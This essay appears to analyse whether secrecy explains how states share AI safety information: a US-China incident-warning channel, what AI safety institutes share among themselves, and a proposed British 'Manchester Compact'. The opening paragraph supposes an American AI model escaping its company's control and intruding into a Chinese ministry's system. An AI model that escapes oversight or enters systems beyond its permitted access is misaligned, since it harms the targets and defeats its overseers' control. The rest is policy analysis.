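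If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Beijing could have taken it for an American cyberattack. A quick warning would have revealed that an American company had lost control of a model, which is embarrassing, and perhaps something about what the model could do, but it need not have revealed how the model worked. The trade-off between transparency and security is mild here, because a few facts can provide a lot of reassurance and China might have discovered the intrusion anyway. It gets worse if China asks follow-up questions, such as how the model got past the ministry's defences.

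Even a useful channel may fail without agreed terms. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. In the same EconoTimes article, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested that they start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. He warned that distrust could still get in the way. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft as one source of distrust. The experts Lim and Kok consulted saw cyber security as an area where the two countries share enough vulnerabilities to cooperate.

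Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen showed the limits of American openness. He praised the agreement on human involvement, but also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was therefore offering China warnings and testing practices while insisting that the United States keep its advantage in capabilities. That is roughly where a government would draw the line if it decided what to share by how much it would help a rival.

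By early December 2026, there was no public report that either government had used the channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments had announced no separate date for the exchange due that month, and it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as that exchange.

Little can be inferred from this silence. There may have been no serious incident, or the governments may still have been choosing staff. If there was an incident, the company responsible may not have told its government. A government could also have sent a warning that neither side made public. States can leave a channel unused for diplomatic reasons too. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, and the ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere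 for talks.

When a company or the press reveals an incident that affected one of the two countries, outsiders can ask whether the other government had sent a warning beforehand. If it knew and said nothing, even though the agreed criteria clearly covered the incident, the likely reason would be secrecy or fear of embarrassment. Neither government has to act on the agreement until a warning is due, so for now it shows only that both were willing to promise warnings to their main rival.

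### What AI safety institutes share with each other

Close allies can share more than rivals do. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it, and later published a report. Access to unreleased models is among the most sensitive things such an institute can share, and the wider network of institutes does not seem to have had similar access.

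*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for deciding what the two institutes should give the rest of the network. An institute should first ask whether sharing an item would build trust, capacity or agreement about risks. If so, it should check whether the item contains sensitive company information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The paper sorts information into three groups based on the answers.

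| What to do | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Low |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research, detailed testing methods, risk forecasts, test results for released models | Leaks that aid misuse; annoyed companies |
| Keep from the full network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Unreleased models and their test results, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Theft, lost company trust, help for rivals |

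Leaks are the risk most closely tied to strategic secrecy. The more people have a piece of information, the more likely it is to leak. A rival state that obtained a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could catch up much faster. Even test results can help a rival by showing which lines of research are worth pursuing.

The institutes also need the trust of AI companies, which they depend on for access to models. Thurnherr warns that if a company's secrets are shared too widely, it may stop cooperating unless the law compels it. An institute could therefore refuse to share information that its own government would be willing to release, and an outsider would probably attribute the refusal to national security.

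Thurnherr's third risk is that sharing safety methods can also give away capabilities. Testers often have to use techniques that bring out a model's dangerous capabilities, and others could use the same techniques to misuse the model. Research that makes a model safer may also make it more reliable, which is useful to a rival. Detailed testing methods are in the middle group for this reason, while general testing standards are in the first.

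Thurnherr also briefly mentions that preparing information takes staff time, that institutes which share everything may all make the same mistakes, and that an institute may find it harder to change a strategy after others have adopted it. Staff time limits capacity even in Britain and the United States, which have more experience than most members.

At the network's first meeting, in November 2024, members committed to sharing research findings, results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate". The material they have published since, such as the joint exercise on testing AI agents, is mostly about method. It belongs mainly in Thurnherr's first group, though the details of the agent tests may belong in the second. Members may also have exchanged more sensitive results in private, so the public record shows only the minimum they have shared.

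If secrecy is why states withhold information, the United States should share more with Britain than with the full network, because the two countries have much the same rivals and long experience of protecting each other's secrets. But there are other reasons to expect this. The two countries' institutes started early, had enough specialists to test a model together and dealt with the same companies. Anthropic also had to agree to the joint test. An American official who trusts a British colleague and already has a procedure for sending files will send more of them, even if no rival would care about the contents.

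Kenya, another member of the network, would make a useful comparison. If the United States sent Kenya its testing standards promptly but withheld results for unreleased models, fear of leaks would be a reasonable explanation. If Kenya had trouble getting even the standards, the reason would more likely be habit or a shortage of staff in either country. A stricter test would be to give Kenya's institute the same secure computers and confidentiality agreements as Britain's. If the results still didn't arrive, missing procedures could not be the reason, though companies might still be refusing consent.

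China isn't a member of the network, but the planned US-China dialogue covers how to test advanced models before release, which is close to what the members exchange. If the dialogue goes ahead as Bessent described, US allies and the main US rival will get some of the same kind of information, but only the closest ally will have had access to an unreleased model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, expects a similar division in tests for the most severe dangers, where governments would classify some tests and scientists could standardise others for open international use.

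Governments share information more narrowly as it becomes more sensitive, which is good evidence that secrecy affects what they release. It is weaker evidence about cases where they share nothing, since even the most distant partner in this comparison is supposed to get something.

### Britain's proposed compact as a coming test

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The United States and China belong to the G20, so each will have to respond to a request for disclosure made outside both the UN and their own dialogue.

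Signatures alone won't reveal much, as the REAIM summits showed. If the United States refused but kept exchanging incident warnings with China, its refusal would most likely be another diplomatic objection, because it would be giving its main rival information it withheld from a group that includes its allies. But the G20 also includes Russia and India, so a report to all its members exposes a weakness to more governments than a private warning does. To account for this, the compact could let a state choose which members receive each report. A state worried about particular rivals would then probably report to the others, while one that objected to the compact itself would still report to nobody.

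Whether secrecy can explain a refusal also depends on the kind of incident. Suppose the compact asked members for short summaries of AI incidents that companies had already described in public, such as the one involving the Australian health service. A government that refused to forward one would have some reason other than secrecy.

Members could also choose between reporting a fault within days and reporting it after a fix. Governments that accepted only the later deadline and met it were probably worried about exposure, though a slow ministry might make the same choice. If governments missed the later deadline too, it would be hard to blame their rivals, because the faults would no longer exist in any system.
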